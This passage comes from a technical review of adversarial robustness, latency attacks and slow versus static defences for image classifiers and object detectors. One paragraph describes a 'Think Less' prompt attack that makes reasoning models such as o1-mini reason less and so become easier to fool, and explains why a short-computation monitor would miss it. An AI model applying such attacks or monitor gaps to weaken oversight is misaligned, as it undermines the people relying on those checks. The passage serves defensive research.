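|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-38, one exit | 83.6% | 42.3% | 79.4 |
| ResNet-38, seven exits | 83.8% | 43.3% | 57.8 |
| MobileNetV2, one exit | 84.4% | 46.9% | 86.9 |
| MobileNetV2, three exits | 84.9% | 47.0% | 60.8 |

The early exits saved 27% to 30% of the computation without reducing robustness. They raised robustness by at most one percentage point, so almost all of the protection comes from adversarial training.

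That point may not be real. The attacks used 20 steps of PGD, and none was designed to control which exit an image took. Hu and colleagues also scored each network by its single most damaging attack. This method favours networks with several exits, as it favoured CNN-F.

In the same paper, a compressed ResNet-38 that does the same work on every image scored 43.0% with 56.8 million multiplications. A fixed network can therefore save about as much computation as the adaptive network with almost the same robustness, and its latency doesn't vary.

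### What a detector would have to do

For a two-stage system to resist attacks, the rule that passes images on has to work as a detector of adversarial images. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which a detector flags suspicious images so that an expert or another system can examine them. Here the other system is the slow model, and the detector would need to meet several conditions:

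- Whatever change the attacker makes within the budget, either the fast label is right or the detector flags the image.
- The detector flags few ordinary images, because every false alarm takes a slow pass. If it flagged 41% of them, as an exact Counter-Attack check would with Mądry and colleagues' network, the 15-millisecond average would rise to 210.
- The detector is fast enough to run on every image.

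The slow model must also label the flagged images correctly, including images designed to fool it.

The first condition is almost as hard to meet as building a robust classifier. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a robust detector for changes up to ε can build a robust classifier for changes up to ε/2. It works as follows:

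1. Run the detector on the submitted image. If it raises no flag, return the label.
2. Otherwise, search all images within ε/2 of the submitted one for any image that the detector does not flag, and return that image's label.

If the attacker has moved the original image by at most ε/2, the search always succeeds, because the original is unflagged and within range. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and every unflagged image within that distance has the right label.

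The resulting classifier is extremely slow, because nobody knows how to do the search efficiently for a large network. But the theorem can still be used to judge published claims. A detector that is 90% robust at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies a classifier that is 90% robust at 4/255. The best known classifier trained without extra data was about 79% robust at that distance. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Later attacks broke many of these detectors completely.

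This makes the claims implausible only if slow computation doesn't make robust classification much easier. Tramèr thought it didn't, because lack of data seemed to limit robustness more than lack of computation did. Someone who expects slow classifiers to be much more robust than fast ones should find a good detector less surprising.

Newer detectors have not clearly solved this problem. The CLIP defence flagged about 81% of images under adaptive attack. If it were the gate of a two-stage system, the fast model would classify the other 19%.

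### Images that cancel the saving

Some attackers want to make the classifier slow. Hong and colleagues designed DeepSloth, which pushes the class probabilities at every exit towards equality, so that the network is never confident enough to stop early. On the VGG-16 network, the attack reduced efficacy from 0.77 to 0.01 and accuracy from 88% to 13%. A variant that tried to preserve the correct label kept accuracy at 81% with an efficacy of 0.02, so a monitor that checked only the labels could easily miss it.

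They also split a network between a small device and a server about 11 milliseconds away. The device normally sent 5% of CIFAR-10 images to the server, for an average delay of 0.5 milliseconds. Under attack it sent 96%, and the average delay rose to about 11 milliseconds, or 22 times as long. On a harder set of images, where the device already sent 67%, the delay rose only from 7.4 to 11 milliseconds. Gu, Gao and colleagues note in their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) that the paper's headline figure of 1.5 to 5 times is the ratio of the added delay to the 2 milliseconds the attacker spends on each image.

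The effect carries over to learned stopping rules. Images made to attack an early-exit network cut SkipNet's computational savings from about 50% to 32% and its accuracy from about 94% to 37%. Adversarial training helped only partly, raising the VGG-16 network's efficacy under attack from 0.01 to about 0.33 but lowering its efficacy on clean images from 0.77 to between 0.53 and 0.61.

### Delays for everyone else

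When many users share the slow stage, an attacker can also delay other people's images. In the EdgeBoost system, changes of up to 8/255 raised the share of images passed to the large model from 46.3% to 99.9%. An attacker who could see only whether the system passed an image on still reached 88.5%, with at most 31 tries per image. The large model labelled 82.4% of the attacked images correctly, down from 90.6% for their clean versions, although the attack didn't target that model.

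Gu and colleagues then simulated a queue using measured processing times. The system received 50 images per second, half of them from attackers, and the large model could process 36.5 per second. Without an attack, about 23 images per second reached the large model. When nearly all the attackers' images were passed on to it, that rate rose to 36.5, its full capacity. The 99th-percentile latency for the ordinary images it processed rose about tenfold, to more than 1.6 seconds. The increase ranged from 2.3 to 12.8 times depending on how requests arrived.

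Their defence limits how many images the slow stage accepts and returns the fast model's label for the rest. In a test where attackers spread their requests over many accounts, a single limit shared by all unauthenticated users cut the 99th-percentile latency for ordinary users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But it also turned away 52% of the images from ordinary unauthenticated users that needed the slow stage, and lowered estimated accuracy from 89.7% to 85.5%.

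This defence protects latency by skipping the slow stage once the limit is reached. An attacker who used up the limit could make the system give doubtful images the fast model's label, which the slow stage was meant to prevent.

### Slowing down object detectors

Object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture, can have variable latency even without early exits. A typical detector proposes many overlapping boxes, then compares them to remove duplicates, and the number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of boxes. In video, a tracker must also match each new box to objects from earlier frames. Slowdown attacks exploit this by creating many phantom boxes.

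The survey by Gu and colleagues describes one attack that raised the number of candidate boxes from 101 to about 19,000. Total latency rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, because removing duplicates is a small part of the work. If a stage normally takes a share *f* of the total time *T*, and the deadline is *D*, an attack on that stage must slow it by a factor of more than

$$1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}$$

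to cause a missed deadline. For a stage that takes 10% of a 30-millisecond system with a 67-millisecond deadline, that factor is about 13.

Trackers are easier to overload because phantom objects accumulate from frame to frame. In one test, an attack called SlowTrack raised the number of tracked objects from about 20 to 1,678 and tracking time from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds.

An independent evaluation, EVADE, found that four published attacks on duplicate removal were less practical than they had seemed. The attacks did not transfer between versions or sizes of the same detector. EVADE also concluded that they could not push latency past limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds when a graphics processor removed the duplicates. It based that conclusion on timing duplicate removal with artificial boxes, not on running every attack on every device.

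One recent defence, a form of adversarial training, raised a detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second. Another, TrackShield, limits how many boxes and tracked objects enter the matching step. It cut tracking time under the SlowTrack attack from 140 to 6.3 milliseconds, and the share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline from 100% to 0.7%. It did not restore tracking accuracy, and its designers did not test it against an attack adapted to it.

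A cap on the number of boxes a detector reports doesn't shorten duplicate removal if the program applies it after making all the comparisons. Any cap can also discard real objects in a crowded street.

Cleaning images first has worked poorly against adaptive attackers. The survey reports that these attackers defeated all twelve simple cleaning methods tested on the EdgeBoost system, including JPEG compression and added noise, and again forced the system to pass on at least 99.8% of images.

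### Stopping too soon

A reasoning model that varies how much it writes also has a stopping rule. Zaremba and colleagues tested a "Think Less" attack, in which part of the prompt makes the model reason less and therefore easier to fool. The attack worked better on o1-mini than on the larger o1-preview. They tested it only on text, but an image that made a vision-language model confident in its initial guess could have a similar effect.

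They point out that a defender can use a monitor to flag unusually short computation, which works when short computation is rare. In the two-stage example, 98% of ordinary images stop after 5 milliseconds, so the monitor wouldn't flag an adversarial image that does the same. A monitor has a better chance of catching slowdown attacks, and Hong and colleagues suggest flagging users whose images get past the early exits unusually often.

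An attacker who gets a reply after 5 milliseconds instead of 505 can tell that the fast model was confident, which helps in searching for an image that the system won't pass on to the slower model. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026), which studies how such timing leaks private information, tested random exits and dummy computation as ways to hide where an image left the network. Both reduced the leak but lost some of the speed gained from exiting early.

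### Budgets set by the worst case

Variable computing time makes it hard to meet a limit on the slowest answers. The 15-millisecond limit allows 1% of answers to be late, so the two-stage system would have to send fewer than 1% of images to its second stage. If it normally sent 0.9%, an attacker could push it over the limit by supplying slightly more than one image in 1,000, all designed to get a low-confidence result from the first stage.

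If every answer must arrive on time, both stages together have to fit the budget. With 67 milliseconds per frame and a 5-millisecond fast stage, the slow stage can take at most 62. A model that fast could run on every frame by itself, so the fast stage saves electricity and hardware but doesn't make a slower model possible. It also gives the attacker a second network to target. Cutting off the slow stage at the deadline would allow a slower model, but any image it didn't finish in time would get the fast stage's label.

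Early stopping is most useful when the time limit is loose and compute is scarce. The shop with a 12-second limit and 460 products a second can accept a worst case of 505 milliseconds, as long as no queue builds up. Running the 500-millisecond model on every product would take about 230 processors, while the two-stage system would need about 7. If attackers made one image in ten look doubtful, the average time would rise from 15 to 64 milliseconds, and the two-stage system would need about 30 processors.

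## Fast and slow defences compared under the same latency budget

Researchers usually compare a slow defence with the same network without the defence. If the defence makes classification take eight times as long, the network without it uses only an eighth of the time allowed. A designer with a deadline could instead use all of that time to run a larger, adversarially trained network that still classifies in one pass.

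### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a slow defence *s* answers within a budget of *T* milliseconds, and write $\hat R$ for robust accuracy under the strongest attack anyone has tried. The gain from being slow is

$$\Delta = \hat R(s) \;-\; \max_{g\ \text{static},\ \text{latency}(g)\le T}\hat R(g).$$

This difference means little unless both sides work under the same conditions:

- The latencies come from the same processor, handling one picture at a time, and include the slowest answers.
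- The test images, the norm and ε are the same.
- Each model faces an attack designed for it, which for a slow defence means more than AutoAttack.
- The training is similar. A network that learned from 500 million generated pictures will beat one that saw only CIFAR-10's 50,000, whatever their latencies.

Slow defences are harder to attack, so any error in $\hat R$ usually flatters them.

The public leaderboard *RobustBench* tests every model with the same attack, but its rules exclude most slow designs, so it cannot provide this comparison. It accepts only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench* that other defences often hinder gradient attacks without adding much robustness, unless they come with a proof, as smoothing does. The rules make the scores more trustworthy. The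 leaderboard's data files record the number of forward passes for each model, but the standings have no latency column.

Croce and colleagues measured slowdowns for the nine defences they attacked again, but they compared each defence with its own underlying network, not with a larger network that takes as long as the defence. They also point out that five of the nine scored well below 50%, a score that even moderately sized static networks beat.

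One of the nine, the neural differential equation, is in RobustBench's model zoo, the downloadable part of the leaderboard. It ranks 17th on CIFAR-10 with 64.20%, below several ordinary networks of the same size. A few other entries run two networks on every picture, which improves clean accuracy but not robustness. On CIFAR-100, one such pair scores 83.1% on clean images and 41.8% under attack, while the most robust single network scores 75.2% and 42.7%.

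### The fast side in 2026

The top CIFAR-10 entry in the model zoo keeps 73.71% accuracy at 8/255. It is a WideResNet-94-16, a residual network with 94 layers that are 16 times the standard width, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024). The zoo's newest entries date from 2024, and at least one later network has scored higher. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 74.97% for ViT-L/2, a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and relates every patch to all the others.

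Both teams trained their networks largely on pictures generated by diffusion models. They used a diffusion model only before training, whereas a purifier runs one on every picture it classifies.

Neither team gives latencies, so the times in this table are rough estimates based on the amount of arithmetic each network does. Wu and colleagues count 38.81 billion multiply-adds per image for a WideResNet-70-16 and 21.85 billion for ViT-B/2, their smaller transformer. The other counts are scaled from those two, using depth and the square of width for the WideResNets and training speed for ViT-L/2. The times are calculated as if each network did arithmetic as fast as ResNet-50 did in batches of 256 in the 2019 speed test.

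| CIFAR-10 network | Multiply-adds | Estimated time | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 5.5 billion | 1 ms | 67.3% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 11 billion | 2 ms | 71.6% |
| ViT-B/2 | 22 billion | 4 ms | 72.5% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 39 billion | 7 ms | 70.7% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 53 billion | 10 ms | 73.7% |
| ViT-L/2 | 71 billion | 13 ms | 75.0% |

Single pictures would probably take longer, because each layer can start only after the previous one finishes, and a narrow layer leaves much of the processor idle. ResNet-50 took 6.31 milliseconds for one picture, or about 0.13 per layer. At that rate, 82 layers take 10 milliseconds and 94 take 12, even if the layers are narrow. All six networks should still finish within a 33-millisecond video frame on 2019 hardware.

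ImageNet networks handle much larger pictures, and the usual perturbation budget for them is 4/255. The best entry in the zoo, a Swin-L transformer with about 197 million parameters, scores 59.68%. Two papers outside the zoo report much higher scores. Wang, Li and colleagues reached 71.0% with ViT-g/14, a transformer with 1,013 million parameters, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). Wu, Huang and colleagues report 71.54% under AutoAttack in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025), and credit generated pictures and larger models.

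Wang and colleagues' method, AdvXL, makes large-scale adversarial training feasible by splitting it into two stages. The first trains the network on 5.12 billion samples, shrunk to 84 pixels across and attacked only lightly. The second is much shorter and uses larger pictures and stronger attacks. Most of the pictures came from the web with captions instead of class labels, so the team trained the network to match each picture to its caption, using a frozen CLIP-style text encoder. Training took about 12 times as much compute as the previous best model.

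Although trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, the network kept 46.7% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, compared with 33.8% for the best earlier network of this kind. One of the main arguments for purifiers over adversarial training had been that adversarially trained networks resist poorly the kinds of change they didn't see in training.

A static network of this size isn't necessarily fast. ViT-g/14 splits a 336-pixel picture into 576 patches and does about one multiply-add per parameter for each patch, or nearly 600 billion in total. That would take about 110 milliseconds on the 2019 processor, longer than three video frames. A chip ten times as fast would take about 11 milliseconds.

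### What a bigger network buys

The next table compares ways of using more computation on each image. The last column gives the gain in robust accuracy per doubling of computation. The last four rows use results from earlier sections.

| Change | Compute per picture | Robust accuracy | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16 | 7× | 67.3% to 70.7% | 1.2 |
| ViT-B/2 to ViT-L/2, equally many passes over the training data | 3× | 71.3% to 72.2% | 0.5 |
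| Same ConvNeXt-L, pictures 320 pixels wide instead of 224 (ImageNet) | 2× | 57.7% to 59.4% | 1.7 |
| Equilibrium model, 40 correction steps on the image | 8× | 49.6% to 51.5% | 0.6 |
| Feedback network, five passes | 5× | 42.3% to 48.9%* | 2.8* |
| Raising confidence in the first guess | 8× | 66.6% to 66.6% | 0 |
| Neural differential equation | 2× | 53.9% to 52.2% | −1.7 |

\* The attack on the feedback network showed signs of gradient masking, so the gain is probably too high.

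Static networks gain between half a point and two points per doubling. The equilibrium model falls within that range, and the feedback network exceeds it only if its score is accurate. The rows differ in starting accuracy and training data, so small differences between them mean little. But a slow design would need to gain more than about two points per doubling to be clearly better than a larger static network.

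The ConvNeXt row shows the closest a static network comes to a slow classifier. ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, gained from running the same trained weights on a larger version of each picture, which gives it more detail than looping over the same pixels would.

Better training often helps more than a slower network does. Wu and colleagues found that tripling the training of the small ViT-B/2 raised its score from 71.3% to 72.5%, a larger gain than they got by switching to the large transformer. Judging by their training speeds, the two options took about as long to train, but the large transformer is slower to run. Wang and colleagues raised one ImageNet network's score under 20 steps of PGD from 54.7% to 62.2% by training it for longer on 400 million additional web images. With ImageNet images alone, a larger network that took more than three times the compute to train gained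 only 0.2 points.

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for a general rule. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on generated datasets of different sizes and quality, then fitted a formula to the loss, which combined performance on clean and attacked pictures. With *N* for the number of parameters and *D* for the number of training pictures,

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} .$$

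The other letters are constants, and two of them, *E* and *B*, depend on how realistic the generated pictures are. A larger network shrinks the second term and more pictures shrink the third. Both have diminishing returns, and neither can reduce the loss below *E*.

By the formula, earlier teams had used networks that were too large and trained them on too few pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters, using the same training compute as the previous record holder, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million. The smaller network scored about one point higher and needed about 70% less computation per picture. They also estimate that halving a network's size while keeping its robustness takes only about 10% more training compute. A designer with a tight latency budget can therefore save some time per picture by training a smaller network with more compute.

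### A ceiling near 90%

The same formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off at about 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfectly realistic training images. Matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ training operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated why there should be a ceiling by asking three team members to label the attacked versions of the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. The three labelled about 64% correctly on average. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

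GPT-4 labelled the same pictures. The team called a picture invalid unless at least two of the four labellers got it right, or one person got it right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had added something that looked like another class. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%.

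A slow classifier that labelled the invalid pictures as people do would still get them wrong. The best fast network scores 75%, so a slow one can gain at most about 15 points on this test, rather than 25. Both estimates of the ceiling are rough because three colleagues are a small sample and the pictures were made to fool a network, not people. An attack aimed at people might fool them more often, which would lower the ceiling.

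### Robustness in 0.4 milliseconds

Some researchers claim that their defences match the robustness of a slow method while adding almost no time. Guesmi and Shafique report that DRIFT is more robust than DiffPure and takes 0.4 milliseconds per ImageNet picture, compared with 5.5 to 17 seconds for DiffPure. DRIFT puts four small filters in front of an ordinary classifier and uses them at random. Each filter has only two layers and changes the picture slightly.

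Training teaches the filters to disagree about how an attacker should change a picture. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss through filter *i*, the agreement between two filters is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = \left(\frac{\langle g_i, g_j\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}\right)^2 ,$$

which is 1 when the gradients lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. Training pushes it, or close stand-ins for it, towards 0. An attacker who averages over the filters then gets directions that partly cancel.

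The 0.4 milliseconds probably covers only the filters, because Guesmi and Shafique give DRIFT's memory use as 0.03 gigabytes, while ResNet-50's parameters, about 25 million of them, take up 0.1 gigabytes at the usual precision. The full latency would then be the classifier's own time plus 0.4 milliseconds, which is still very fast.

DRIFT's robustness is less certain. Guesmi and Shafique attacked it themselves, with 40 steps at 4/255. On a ResNet, it kept 50.1% accuracy under AutoAttack with averaging over the random filters. When they added BPDA, accuracy rose to 58.7%. The filters are differentiable, so BPDA's approximate gradients weren't needed and only weakened the attack. Guesmi and Shafique still highlight the 58.7% figure.

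Their theory also leaves out the most relevant attack, in which someone who knows the defence looks for an image that fools all four filters. It only bounds how well an image made against one filter transfers to the others. Adding the terms that make gradients disagree raised accuracy under their adaptive PGD attack from 3.7% to 53.8%. Either few images fool every filter, or 40 steps along conflicting gradients are too few to find them. Guesmi and Shafique checked that the gradients were accurate and that the loss changed smoothly around a picture. These checks can catch a missing or wrong gradient, but DRIFT is designed to have correct gradients that conflict. A stronger test would average all four gradients exactly at each step and run for thousands of steps from many starting points.

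The comparison with adversarial training is weak too. Guesmi and Shafique's adversarially trained ResNet scored 64.4% on clean pictures and 3.1% under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with nearly the same clean accuracy, 64.0%, that keeps 35.0% at the same ε. The test pictures also seem easier than usual, since DRIFT scored 84.7% on clean ones, while the undefended ResNet-50 in RobustBench scores 76.5%. The 50.1% therefore can't be compared with the 59.7% of the best network in the zoo.

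### Thirty-three milliseconds

If a car's camera records 30 frames per second and its classifier takes 5 milliseconds per image, the classifier can run six times in the 33 milliseconds between frames. At 100 km/h, the car moves about 0.9 metres between frames.

A defence that takes eight times as long needs 40 milliseconds and misses the next frame. The one defence among the nine that was this slow added no robustness, so the delay would bring no benefit. A purifier that takes 0.2 seconds spans six frames, during which the car travels 5.6 metres. DiffPure takes 11 seconds, which spans 330 frames, and the car travels about 300 metres in that time.

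Six purifiers in rotation could clean every frame, but each result would still arrive 5.6 metres late. A two-stage system would leave only 28 milliseconds for its slow stage.

The feedback network with five passes fits within the frame at 25 milliseconds, as does the differential equation model at 10. The static network can use the whole frame too. At the rate of the WideResNets in the table, six times the computation would add about three points, and the static network's scores would come from a much more reliable test.

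### Two seconds

Suppose a website has two seconds to check each uploaded picture, enough time to run the same classifier 400 times. Seven of the nine defences would fit within this limit, while the two with slowdowns of 407 and 518 would not. DiffPure still takes too long, even at the 4.1 seconds measured on a data-centre processor, but the faster purifier NADD fits, as does smoothing with 100 noisy copies.

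The next table applies the published slowdowns to a 5-millisecond classifier. Purifier times are for ImageNet-sized pictures, and static network times are the estimates above. Accuracies are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 unless marked otherwise.

| Option | Latency | Fits 33 ms | Fits 2 s | Robust accuracy | Strength of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 12 ms | Yes | Yes | 73.7% | Strong: AutoAttack on a static network |
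| ViT-L/2 | 13 ms | Yes | Yes | 75.0% | Strong: the same |
| Feedback network, five passes | 25 ms | Yes | Yes | 48.9%* | Weak: signs of masking |
| Raising confidence in the first guess | 40 ms | No | Yes | 66.6% | Strong: attack uses labels only |
| Generative model, average of ten results | 0.9 s | No | Yes | 33.7% | Strong: adaptive |
| NADD | 1.1 s | No | Yes | 59.5% | Fairly strong: adaptive, by its designers |
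| DiffPure | 4 to 11 s | No | No | 46.8% | Strong: adaptive |
| DRIFT | 5.4 ms | Yes | Yes | 50.1%*† | Uncertain: by its designers |
| ViT-g/14 (AdvXL) | 110 ms | Only on newer chips | Yes | 71.0%† | Strong: AutoAttack on a static network |
| Smoothing, 100 copies | 0.15 s | No | Yes | 49%‡ | Proof |
| DBLP | 0.2 s | No | Yes | 75.6%*† | Weak: no averaging over noise mentioned |

\* This figure is probably too high. † This figure is for ImageNet at 4/255 and is not comparable with those for CIFAR-10. ‡ This figure is proven for ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and is not comparable with any other row.

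Among the CIFAR-10 rows with strong or fairly strong tests, both static networks keep more accuracy than every slow defence, partly because they had more training data, and they take less time. Guesmi and Shafique's ImageNet test of DiffPure with a ResNet allows a comparison between networks closer in size. DiffPure kept 36.4% accuracy at 4/255, about the same as the 35.0% that RobustBench's ResNet-50 keeps in a single pass, but it took 17 seconds per picture. The two were tested on different pictures.

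Static networks, however, can't easily use all of a two-second budget. Even the 2019 processor could run ViT-g/14 about 18 times in that time, but a network 18 times as large would take an enormous amount of compute to train adversarially. A slow defence added to a robust network could use the idle time. None of the five optimising defences that Croce and colleagues tested on adversarially trained networks made good use of it, and the published scores for DiffPure and NADD come from cleaning images for ordinary classifiers.
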